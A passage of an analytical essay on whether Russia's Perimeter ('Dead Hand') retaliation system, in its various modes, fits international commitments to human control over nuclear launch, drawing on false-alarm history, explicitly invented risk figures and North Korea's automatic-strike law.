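An official in Moscow could reply that the norm is about AI and doesn't apply to old machinery like Perimeter. On this view, governments promised human control because they were worried about neural networks and language models, and a circuit that compares an air-pressure reading with a fixed threshold is neither.

Only paragraph 2 of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 limits its promise to AI; the other promises are worded more broadly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by the American news site Vox, said that any decision on nuclear use "must rest with humans — not machines". The word "machines" covers a relay as well as AI.

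The reasons behind the norm apply to old equipment too. The Assembly's preamble lists malfunction, intrusion and misleading outputs among the dangers of AI. A relay can stick, an enemy can tamper with a sensor cable, and a worn instrument can give a false reading. If the norm covered only AI, it would allow the machine that Khalin says exists. Vox reports that, by all indications, nobody is trying to build the AI-run doomsday machine that such a norm would prohibit.

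### The officer and the red light

Russia's better answer is that officers release the order. The American security website War on the Rocks describes the Dead Hand as a system that would automatically delegate launch authority to a lower-level official, who would still have to decide whether to launch. If the system would work this way, the second premise is false.

But suppose the officer has orders to turn the key whenever a red light comes on. Podvig had this officer in mind when he asked "does it really matter how the key is turned?" If a wire from the light to the key would produce the same outcome, the officer's control over the launch is nominal.

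Researchers who study autonomous weapons have worked on this problem since about 2013, when campaigners began to demand "meaningful" human control. The campaigners added the adjective because someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him would still count as a human in the loop. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015) argue that operators should make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, the weapon and the context, and have trained on a weapon that works as designed. The officer in the bunker is conscious and presumably well trained, but he can learn from the light only that the instruments agree, so he doesn't know how many warheads fell or who fired them.

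In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that bear on them. "Tracing" requires at least one person who designed or operated the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. If a Russian warhead exploded by accident while the lines to Moscow were down, the accident would be a decisive reason not to retaliate, but an officer who had to follow the light signal couldn't act on that reason, so tracking would fail. Tracing may still succeed, because the leaders and designers knew how the system worked, and they would then be responsible for a launch that nobody meaningfully controlled.

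The officer might still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, for a person who has little influence over an automated system but takes the responsibility when it fails. A government that keeps an officer at the key only for appearances puts him in that position.

Podvig's doubts about human operators come partly from an American case. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on his website, reconstructs it from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD, the command that received data from all the warning sensors, saw no attack and, according to one account, immediately told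 the Strategic Air Command. The duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

At 2:39 an officer at the Pentagon opened a conference call about the supposed attack, and ten minutes later he raised it to a higher level. By then, according to a report to the Senate, staff at every command post were convinced that the data were wrong. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific anyway. The alert ended 33 minutes after it began. The fault, which came from a 47-cent computer chip, returned three days later, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again.

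The operators could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He thinks a checklist option such as "I don't trust this thing" might have helped, since nobody felt free to invent one.

The episode is less damning than it sounds, because starting an engine is reversible and nobody convened the top-level conference that would have brought in the president. But the American operators were in a much better position than a crew under Mount Kosvinsky would be. They were used to alarms, because sensor signals led to 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year, and they could telephone NORAD. At Kosvinsky the light would probably come on for the first time in anyone's career, and the crew would have lost contact with the people it would normally call.

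Even so, whether an officer or a circuit turns the key matters if the officer can do anything else. Khodorkovsky notes that an officer can hesitate and recheck the readings. An officer can also look for evidence that the designers never connected to the panel, for example by finding out whether foreign radio stations are still broadcasting their usual programmes, whereas a circuit performs only the checks built into it.

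The officer's contribution can be described by *f*, the chance that he refuses when the light is wrong, and *r*, the chance that he refuses when the attack is real. Both are zero for a circuit and for an officer who always obeys, so neither prevents any mistaken launches. An officer who refuses at random half the time has *f* = *r* = 0.5, so he prevents half of all mistaken launches but also half of the retaliation that his leaders wanted. Judgement makes *f* larger than *r*. With *f* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the officer would stop six in ten mistaken launches and one in ten intended ones.

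These values are invented, and nobody has real ones for a reserve post. The nearest evidence is the mistaken preliminary command of the 1970s, which all but one missile division ignored. It suggests that *f* can be high when officers know the routine and notice something odd. But that message arrived in peacetime and couldn't launch anything, so it was much easier to ignore than a red light during a nuclear war would be.

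The two numbers also don't account for one kind of refusal. An officer may be certain that the attack is real and still refuse, because killing millions of people would no longer protect anyone. That choice doesn't depend on how good the sensors are. A planner who wants to guarantee retaliation would see such a refusal as a defect, and orders and training exist partly to prevent it. But someone who wants human conscience as well as human judgement to constrain nuclear use, as Australia's foreign minister does, would see it as a main reason to have a person in the bunker.

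Podvig is therefore right about a perfectly obedient crew, but real officers might disobey, and that possibility distinguishes them from a circuit. This doesn't help Russia's case much if it has ordered them to comply, because a government can hardly claim credit for human control that depends on people defying its orders.

### Consent given in advance

For automatic mode, Russia would need to argue instead that its leaders made the decision when they enabled the system. This argument has some merit. People often make choices that take effect later, as in wills and instructions to their doctors, and a will is still a human decision even though the person who made it is dead when it takes effect.

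A landmine is a less comfortable comparison. The soldier who lays it makes a decision and is responsible for what follows, but he hasn't decided to kill the particular farmer who steps on it ten years later, because he knew nothing about the farmer. A leader who enables automatic retaliation similarly knows that missiles will fly if the conditions are met, but not whether the explosions that meet them will come from an attack or an accident, or from one warhead or a thousand. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have let a single explosion go unanswered, but equipment that reacts to a single explosion would not give them that option.

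Consent given in advance comes closer to a decision about nuclear use when the leader knows more about the attack, when the consent lasts for a shorter time and when he can still withdraw it. By the first two measures, consent given after a warning comes closer than consent given at the start of a crisis. In both cases, leaders can no longer withdraw their consent by the time a reserve post can act on it, because the post acts only after it has lost contact with them. Even a president who survives in a shelter can't call off the launch if his communications are cut.

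The American strategist Herman Kahn, who explored the idea of an automatic doomsday machine in 1960, recognised that a device nobody can switch off would frighten an enemy, which is an advantage for a designer who wants to deter an attack. He rejected the device because nobody could control it.

*Insurance against apocalypse*, an article from the Belarusian state publisher SB News, defends Perimeter by saying that other nuclear powers have their own means of launching a final retaliatory strike. The source is partisan, but its claim is true of Britain and used to be true of the United States.

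A new British prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and prime ministers keep the contents secret. Historians mention four options: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the commander has to establish that the government is gone, reportedly by checking, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

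The British prime minister's letter and Russia's preliminary command both give consent in advance, but the letter is further from a decision about a real attack, at least if Russian leaders send the command only after a warning. The prime minister writes the letter in peacetime, perhaps years before anyone reads it. In 2022, Britain promised human control over all critical actions. It renewed the promise in 2025 and kept the letters throughout, so it evidently sees no conflict. This position is reasonable because people carry out every later step that matters. Even if the letter orders retaliation, the commander must judge whether the government still exists, and he needs his crew's help to launch the missiles.

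If Britain's letters of last resort satisfy the norm, the Dead Hand arrangement can't breach it merely because the leaders are dead or consented beforehand. If Russian officers judge the evidence for themselves, the arrangement closely resembles the British one, but automatic mode has no British counterpart.

The United States relied on pre-delegation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them without the time or means to reach the president, and Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this authority. The commanders would have judged the situation themselves, so humans would still have made the decision, though the public expected it to be the president. The American commitment to human control, as quoted by Vox, requires a person to take part in every critical step that informs or carries out "decisions by the President".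 Read literally, this doesn't cover a decision by a general whom the president authorised in advance. Russian doctrine also names only the president, so both countries have left the same gap for cases in which the president is dead.

The closest American counterpart to Perimeter in the strict sense was the Emergency Rocket Communications System. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Air Force kept a few Minuteman missiles that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In a war, commanders would have loaded a launch order into the transmitter and fired the missile. Bomber and missile crews who received the broadcast would have had to authenticate the order and carry it out. A command missile is therefore compatible with human control when people both decide on the order and carry it out.

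Soviet engineers took people out of the last step, since a surviving silo missile launches on the signal without any action by its crew. This counts against Perimeter under the Western undertaking, which covers "executing" a decision as well as making it. But a missile crew cannot tell whether a valid order is justified, so bypassing the crew removes people who could refuse but loses very little information. Leaving out the officers at a reserve post would be a bigger loss, because they can see the sensor readings.

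### A trained classifier in place of the thresholds

Suppose that Russian engineers replace the fixed sensor thresholds with a neural network trained to recognise nuclear explosions from seismic, light, pressure and radiation readings. The network produces a probability, and if it is above 0.99, the equipment treats an attack as confirmed. Nothing else changes, and the leaders have selected automatic mode.

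The new version involves as many human acts as the old one. Yet paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23 applies to the new version, whereas it did not cover the old version's thresholds under the definition of AI that Mennesson and Harjani use. In a 2023 post, however, Podvig suspects that AI may differ from older technology only in degree, since people have long based nuclear decisions on computer-processed information.

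But the change does weaken consent in advance. A leader who enables the old version knows he has agreed to a launch if contact is lost and each reading passes its limit. With the new version, he agrees to a launch whenever the network's output is high enough, and nobody can list beforehand all the combinations of readings that would cause one. Because the engineers have no recordings of a nuclear attack on Russia, they would have to train the network on old weapons tests, earthquakes and simulations, and a real war might resemble none of these. Tracing, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, becomes harder because fewer people, if any, understand what the system will do.

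A crew would also find its work harder, because an officer who doubts a pressure reading can ask whether the gauge is broken but has much less to question when a screen shows 0.997. Podvig adds that calling a higher command centre may not help if the people there don't know how the software reached its assessment either.

Still, a good classifier might reject false signals that would pass fixed thresholds. The same software could then make a mistaken launch less likely while weakening human control.

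### A norm that Russia never accepted

Moscow's simplest reply is that it never agreed to any of this.

Russia had an unusual opportunity to change this on 19 November 2026, when Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) described the meeting as a chance to work out rules for controlling nuclear arms. Eight days earlier, Kim Hee-won's *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that limits on AI in nuclear command had become a main item on the agenda, while harder subjects such as Ukraine had dropped off it. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which also relied on the *South China Morning Post*, went further, saying that the three countries were seeking an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

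Xi, Trump and Putin seem not to have reached an agreement on human control over nuclear launch at their Shenzhen summit. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* summarises their joint declaration, in which they committed themselves to talks on nuclear risk reduction, with no timetable, and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. The summary contains no promise of human control, and most reporters would have mentioned one because it had been expected. The talks could still produce one.

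Whether Russia's refusal matters depends on the accusation. The charge that Russia has broken an undertaking fails, because Russia gave none that clearly covers retaliation its leaders have enabled in advance. Britain, France and the United States would each break their own promise if they built and enabled an automatic mode.

A critic may instead mean that Russia's arrangement conflicts with a standard that other states have set, whether or not Russia has accepted it. Russia never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but other governments and campaigners still criticise its use of them. Their criticism has political and moral force, but it doesn't show that Russia has violated the treaty. Similarly, the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 can judge Russia by what they demanded. Russia is subject to the norm only in this sense, and doesn't owe anyone compliance.

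Whether a system breaches the norm is a separate question from how dangerous it is. A president who launches on warning because of a false alarm has kept to the China–US affirmation, since a human made the decision, but has still started a nuclear war by mistake. Automatic retaliation requires a preliminary command, lost contact and confirmed explosions, so it might cause fewer mistaken launches than a president with six minutes to decide. Its defenders also say that it makes a hasty launch less likely.

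### The four states of the system

Whether Perimeter conflicts with other states' standards depends on the condition the system is in. The table treats each text as if Russia had accepted it. It leaves out early-warning software, which could conflict with the 2022 undertaking in every row. It also assumes that the officers in the bunker can't interrupt automatic mode, which no public source confirms or denies.

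| State of the system | British, French and American undertaking, 2022 | China–US affirmation, 2024 | Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Meets it: nobody can launch until the leaders act | Meets it: no weapon can fly before a human decision | Meets it: people keep the system off and can leave it off | Applies only if the system contains AI; Russia would then still owe a published policy |
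| Enabled, with a crew free to judge | Probably meets it: officers assess the attack and release the order, though silo missiles then launch without crews | Meets it: officers decide on the evidence of an actual attack | Meets it: officers can stop the sequence | Meets the ban on autonomous initiation: AI may inform the officers, but they decide |
| Enabled, with a crew bound to comply | Probably fails: humans are involved, but their control is nominal | Doubtful: only the leaders' advance consent could count as the decision | Doubtful: a person watches the system but has no permission to stop it | With AI, probably fails in substance: the software's output settles the matter. Without AI, does not apply |
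| Enabled in automatic mode | Fails: no human confirms the attack or issues the order, and both actions are critical | Probably fails: the leaders approved a rule before they knew the facts | Probably fails: nobody can stop a launch once the conditions are met | With AI, fails: the system initiates nuclear use itself. Without AI, does not apply |

Russia could run Dead Hand as Yarynich described it, with officers who decide for themselves whether to launch, and still satisfy nearly everything in the table except the request to publish a policy. It could therefore accept the norm without giving up Perimeter.

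A system whose crew is bound to comply meets the norm little better than one in automatic mode. The officers' presence satisfies the word "involvement" in the Western undertaking, but little else. An inspector visiting the bunker could not tell whether the crew was free to refuse, because the chairs, keys and lights would be the same either way. That depends on the officers' orders and training, and on what would happen to someone who refused.

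The case against automatic mode is strongest under the 2022 undertaking. Under the China–US affirmation, Russia would have an arguable defence if its leaders had enabled the mode in response to a warning, but a very weak one if they had enabled it days earlier as a precaution. The conclusion under paragraph 1 could change if officers turned out to have a switch that stops the sequence, since they could then oversee the system even though it could operate without them.

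Podvig is more concerned about automation at an earlier stage, in the assessment of early-warning data in both Russia and the United States, and in Russia also in the issuing of the preliminary command. He points out that the people who perform these steps may themselves act automatically. If Russia's leaders sent the preliminary command simply because a screen showed a massive attack, their consent would be as nominal as that of the officer who turns the key in the bunker.

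## Whether assured retaliation gives leaders more time to decide

Perimeter's defenders say that automation late in the launch process protects human judgement at the early stage that worries Podvig. A leader who sees an uncertain warning may fear that if he waits, he will die before he can give an order and the attacker will go unpunished. If he is sure that retaliation will follow anyway, they argue, he can wait to find out whether the missiles are real.

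Thompson heard this argument in 2009 from Yarynich and from Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. Zheleznyakov said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because attackers would be punished whatever happened. Yarynich said it existed "to avoid a tragic mistake". In Thompson's account, leaders who saw an ominous but ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down. Sensors can confirm a nuclear explosion at home far more easily than a distant launch, so leaders who wait get better evidence.

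David Hoffman told ABC News in October 2009 that the system's purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States. He imagined a leader reasoning, "If I'm wiped out, I know there will be retaliation." Bruce Blair said in the same report that relieving this pressure made a launch on a false warning less likely and "made everyone safer".

These four men's accounts are not independent, since Hoffman and Blair both drew on Yarynich. None of the four ever had to decide whether to launch, and no Soviet leader is on record saying that Perimeter made him more patient. The project also began with a worry about jamming, so its supporters may have recognised only later that it could give leaders more time. But a system can calm leaders even if its designers did not intend it to.

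### What the argument assumes

The argument that assured retaliation gives leaders more time to decide works only if leaders know about Perimeter and trust it, that trust changes what they do, and the system rarely makes mistakes of its own.

A leader's trust that retaliation will happen conflicts with the main safeguard against mistakes, which is the officers' ability to hold back. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." That is comforting to anyone who fears an accidental launch, but it means a leader can't be sure of retaliation, and that certainty was supposed to let him wait. Hoffman told ABC News that people disagree about whether the officers would act like cogs in a machine or deliberate first. The more they deliberate, the less sure a leader can be of retaliation. Automatic mode would remove his doubts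 about the officers, but they would no longer have a chance to catch an error.

The system also may not have changed leaders' behaviour much. The Soviet Union had planned to ride out an attack since the early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter went on duty, so its leaders were already prepared to wait. Podvig adds that they were not under pressure to launch their missiles before losing them, because they expected enough of the missiles to survive.

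Perimeter may still have helped them keep to this policy once the Pershing II arrived. Thompson writes that Kremlin planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact, longer than the six minutes in other accounts but still very short. If a few warheads could kill the leadership that quickly, riding out an attack made sense only if someone else could send the order to retaliate.

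Yet as Perimeter neared completion, the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way. Russian doctrine has allowed launch on warning of ballistic missiles since 2020, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suggests that such statements may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that they don't show that Russia prefers launch on warning. Even so, a government that fully relied on assured retaliation would have less reason to reserve the right to fire early.

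Blair told ABC News that Perimeter's survival reflected both countries' continued reliance on launch on warning. That is an odd inference, because a country that always launched on warning would have little use for a system designed to retaliate after explosions. But Russia can keep both options, so Perimeter allows its leaders to wait without ensuring that they will.

### A numerical example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in a given year a false alarm reaches the leader with probability *p* = 0.01, and that he would launch on it with probability *q* = 0.2. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then

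*p* × *q* = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500.

If assured retaliation cuts the chance that he launches to *q*′ = 0.02, the risk falls to 0.0002, or one in 5,000. The system has removed a risk of 0.0018. But it also adds a risk, *a*, that the retaliation system itself causes a mistaken launch. It makes the world safer only if

*a* < *p* × (*q* − *q*′) = 0.0018.

The table shows how the total depends on both the leader and the system.

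| Case | Chance that the leader launches on a false alarm | Risk from the leader | Risk added by the system | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Leader becomes much more patient | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Leader becomes somewhat more patient | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| Leader's behaviour doesn't change | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
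| Leader becomes much more patient, but the system is unreliable | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0022 |

If the system doesn't change how the leader behaves, it adds its own risk of error without any benefit, so even a very reliable one makes matters slightly worse. His behaviour might not change because he has never heard of the system, doesn't trust it, or would fire early anyway to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched.

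The leader may also have been patient without Perimeter. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would not have launched before an explosion, *q*, the chance of launching on warning, was already close to zero. With *q* = 0.01, even a system that made the leader perfectly patient would remove a risk of only 0.0001, so it would reduce the overall risk only if its own errors were rarer than that. The defence of Perimeter is therefore strongest for a country whose leaders are inclined to launch on warning, and on Podvig's account Soviet leaders were not.

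The added risk *a* depends heavily on when leaders send the preliminary command. It is the product of three probabilities: that leaders enable the system when no attack is coming, that the remaining conditions are then met by mistake, and that the officers release the order anyway. Suppose leaders enable the system only when a false alarm reaches them, so the first probability is 0.01. The system then helps as long as the product of the other two is below 0.18. If the system is enabled for half an hour, that product should be well below 0.18.

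If leaders enable the system at the start of every serious crisis, and such a crisis comes once in ten years, the first probability rises to 0.1 and the product of the other two must stay below 0.018. The system would also be enabled for days, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong. Leaders who enable it early to avoid a rushed decision may therefore lose much of the safety they hoped to gain.

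Confidence in the system could encourage leaders to send the preliminary command on weak evidence, if they see it as a way to postpone the decision to launch. Podvig notes that the threshold for the command is "not prohibitively high", because it isn't a launch order.

### One explosion in Moscow

Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together caused the system to signal wrongly that a war had begun. Yarynich replied that a human would still stand in the way, emphasizing that the people in the bunker "can" launch. He was probably right not to worry much about this example, because it requires several unrelated accidents at once.

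A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, which could come from a terrorist bomb or an accident while a Russian warhead was being transported, is a more serious problem. The explosion would trip the sensors, and it might also destroy the General Staff's command post, kill the leaders and cut the lines to the reserve posts. If it did, one event would meet two conditions that look like separate checks.

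Suppose, again with invented numbers, that during a crisis the chance of an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion is 0.001, and the chance that a reserve post loses contact for an unrelated reason is 0.01. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.00001. If the explosion happens in Moscow and has a 0.5 chance of cutting the links itself, the chance of both is 0.0005, 50 times as high.

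Engineers could reduce this danger by requiring the system to detect explosions in several parts of the country. But the system has to work after a decapitating strike, which might consist of a few warheads on Moscow. The more explosions it must detect, the more likely it is to fail after such a strike. The number and locations of explosions that a reserve post must detect are not public.

The preliminary command is the main protection against a launch in response to a terrorist nuclear bomb. If leaders send it only after a missile warning, the bomb would have to go off by coincidence within the same half hour as a false alarm, unless the terrorists knew about the alarm. The dangerous case is a long crisis in which leaders have enabled the system in advance. An officer who still had access to radar and satellite data might then notice that neither had detected a missile before the explosion.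 He might also ask why an enemy would attack with only one bomb.

Judging by past accidents, an accidental nuclear explosion seems unlikely. Podvig describes several accidents with armed Soviet missiles, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. In September 1977 a missile exploded while a crew was loading it into a submarine in Kamchatka, and its warhead landed in the water undamaged. He thinks that even an accidental detonation would probably not lead to escalation in most cases. That judgement depends on leaders being able to investigate before they respond. If the explosion killed them, the officers at the reserve post would have to investigate instead.

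### How people handled earlier errors

The best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, is often cited as proof that one person's judgement can prevent a nuclear war. The computer at Stanislav Petrov's bunker first reported a single launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which together amounted to a "missile attack" warning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) credited Petrov with "good judgment" at a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

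According to Podvig's 2025 paper, Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning besides the visual picture, which showed no launches. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and the United States would hardly start a war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and operators knew it produced false alarms. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

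Podvig doesn't dispute Petrov's account, but he calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Several command centres stood between Petrov and the leadership, and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the error without him. Blair, however, believed that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account fits better with what is known of Soviet procedure, although nobody can know how frightened leaders would have behaved.

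Perimeter was not yet on duty during the Petrov incident, so the case is not evidence that the system gave leaders more time to decide. It does suggest that the Soviet Union already had much of the protection that defenders credit to Perimeter, because its operators were sceptical and it habitually waited for explosions before retaliating.

Two less famous alarms support the same conclusion. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and its data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a computer treated the trajectory of an American missile, which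 operators used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so a yearly probability of 0.01 would be far too low for alarms at that level. The numerical example depends on how many alarms went on to the political leaders, which is much less clear.

The mistaken command of the 1970s, which most missile divisions ignored, is evidence about people further down the chain. Podvig called it a preliminary command in his September 2026 post, following the wording of Yarynich's book. But he explains in his 2025 paper that Yarynich used the term for an order to raise the alert level, not for the command that connects the launch links. The incident was therefore further from a launch than the name suggests.

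A technical malfunction had automatically generated the order and sent it to about thirty command centres, only one of which obeyed. Automated circuits would have carried out the order at all of them. But the scepticism that saved the officers from an error might also make them ignore a genuine command, which would undermine the certainty of retaliation that the case for Perimeter depends on.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

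A retaliation system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew of Perimeter, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of it. If American planners had believed that a strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet missile force, a system they didn't know about would not have discouraged them, however well it worked.

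Secrecy looks less foolish if the system's purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, because only they had to know about it. Thompson and Hoffman report that secrecy was also meant to stop the United States from finding a way to disable the system. Soviet leaders would have trusted it less if they thought the enemy had studied its weak points, so in this respect secrecy made the system more reassuring.

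The calming effect of assured retaliation could also weaken if too few people knew about Perimeter. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was built, told Thompson that nobody had informed him about it. His not knowing hardly mattered for a launch decision, because he had no part in one. But Zheleznyakov's "hotheads" and any adviser who might urge a leader to fire before it was too late would calm down only if they knew that retaliation was assured.

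Secrecy also kept Washington from knowing that Moscow felt able to wait. An American president who expected Soviet leaders to fire at the first warning had more reason to fear a Soviet launch in a crisis, and perhaps to act first himself. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain to the United States its emphasis on delayed retaliation. He doubts that Americans would have believed an explanation, since they were very sceptical of the 1982 Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

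By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to talk about Perimeter openly, so that the system could deter enemies as well as restrain Russia's own leaders. He warned that silence meant "more risk in future crises". Russia has since confirmed that Perimeter exists, which provides most of the deterrent value, because an attacker who merely suspects that Russia could still retaliate has to plan for it. But Russia has not said when its leaders would send the preliminary command, and other governments would need to know that to judge whether Perimeter makes a mistaken launch less likely.

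## How far agreement on human control extends

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear launch in some form, but none of the nine voted for resolution 80/23. The table shows each state's position in November 2026.

| State | Declaration on human control over nuclear use | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Undertaking with Britain and France (2022, renewed 2025); affirmation with China (2024) | Against |
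| Britain | Undertaking with France and the United States (2022, renewed 2025) | Against |
| France | Undertaking with Britain and the United States (2022, renewed 2025) | Against |
| China | Affirmation with the United States (2024) | Abstained |
| India | Statement to the First Committee (October 2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | None known | Abstained |
| Israel | None known | Against |
| Russia | None known; its doctrine names the president as the decision-maker | Against |
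| North Korea | None known; a 2022 law provides for an automatic strike | Against |

"None known" is weak evidence that Pakistan has made no promise, because its diplomats may have endorsed the principle in a speech that few people noticed. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise human control over their launch. The four states without a promise hold about 47 percent of the world's warheads, nearly all of them Russian, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025.

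India probably gave up little by its endorsement. ORF saw few signs in April 2026 that India would automate its nuclear command soon, because politicians keep firm control of the weapons and the country's military AI industry is still young. Russia and North Korea, the two states with a reported or declared automatic arrangement, have not promised human control over launch.

### North Korea's automatic strike

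North Korea has written automatic nuclear strikes into law, a policy Russia has never officially confirmed having. According to IFANS's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, North Korea's parliament passed the law unanimously on 8 September 2022. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes the state news agency as saying that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

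This condition is much easier to meet than those for a Russian reserve post, because the North Korean sentence doesn't mention lost contact, nuclear explosions or a preliminary command. A conventional missile that damaged a command bunker could meet it, even if Kim Jong Un could still telephone his generals.

Ankit Panda, an American analyst of nuclear policy, told Reuters that the law's wording may mean a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim were killed. On that reading, "automatically" means that the law orders people to retaliate, not that a machine launches the missiles. Someone would also have to judge whether the command system was in danger, which is harder to measure than an explosion. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* reads the clause literally and warns that it greatly increases the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation. The paper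 also expects the body that assists Kim with nuclear decisions to have only a nominal role.

Panda's reading is more plausible, since there is no public evidence that North Korea has built a machine to do this. But even on that reading, the arrangement would not be much safer. An official who must retaliate "immediately" has no time to check whether the attack is what it seems, so he resembles the Russian officer who must turn his key whenever the light comes on.

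In May 2026 many news stories said that North Korea had just written an automatic strike into its constitution. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* is one example, but it attributes the sentence it quotes to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, and the wording is almost the same as in 2022. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes a similar claim in its headline, but the article itself distinguishes the constitution from the law.

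The new Article 89 of North Korea's constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to a nuclear command organisation, whose members he appoints. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) stresses that he "may" delegate this authority, so he does not have to. The relevant article in the 2023 version made him commander of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons; Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* prints the two versions side by side. North Korea put the official text online in November 2026, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that it confirmed earlier reports of greater authority for Kim.

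The amendment therefore adds a legal basis for pre-delegation and, as far as anyone has reported, leaves the older automatic clause in place. Parliament adopted it on 23 March 2026, less than four weeks after an Israeli attack, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called Iran "the wake-up call". The attack may explain the delegation clause, but not the automatic clause, which is more than three years older.

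### What a state can keep while honouring its promise

The five states that have endorsed human control agree only that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A state can honor that commitment and still have several arrangements that most people would not associate with human control.

Agreement on human control leaves open whether leaders may delegate launch authority in advance, known as pre-delegation. In January 2003 India's government announced that only the civilian political leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation. The same statement approved alternate chains of command for retaliation in all eventualities. India has not published who is in those chains or what those people may do if the political leaders are dead. Its 2026 statement that humans should take the decision is consistent with either a prime minister or a general taking it.

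The declarations leave unclear whether leaders who approve a rule for retaliation beforehand have made the decision to retaliate.

Automated warning is consistent with the narrow promise as long as a person decides after seeing the warning. But Podvig writes that the warning system and the preliminary command, which come before the launch order, are already automated, and this automation worries him more than the reserve posts do.

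The structure of the Russian system supports him, because the leaders' launch order and a reserve post's order both depend on the preliminary command. If leaders normally send that command because a computer reports an attack, an error in the computer affects both orders. Automatic mode at a reserve post affects only the post's order, and only after contact is lost. Warning systems also run every day, whereas a reserve post may never have to act.

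Podvig is probably right that errors are more likely to begin with a mistaken warning than at the last step before launch, but errors at the last step are the hardest to undo. People can still correct a mistaken warning, in Russia's case by waiting for explosions. If a reserve post in automatic mode wrongly registers that its conditions are met, there may be nobody left to correct it.

Governments are interested in AI for the stage that worries him. ORF reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison, for the European Leadership Network, of how Americans, Chinese and Russians write about AI in nuclear command. Writers in all three countries see uses for it in early warning. Russian sources mention detecting threats quickly, radars that recognise targets better than older algorithms can, and help with planning retaliation. These discussions don't establish what anyone has installed.

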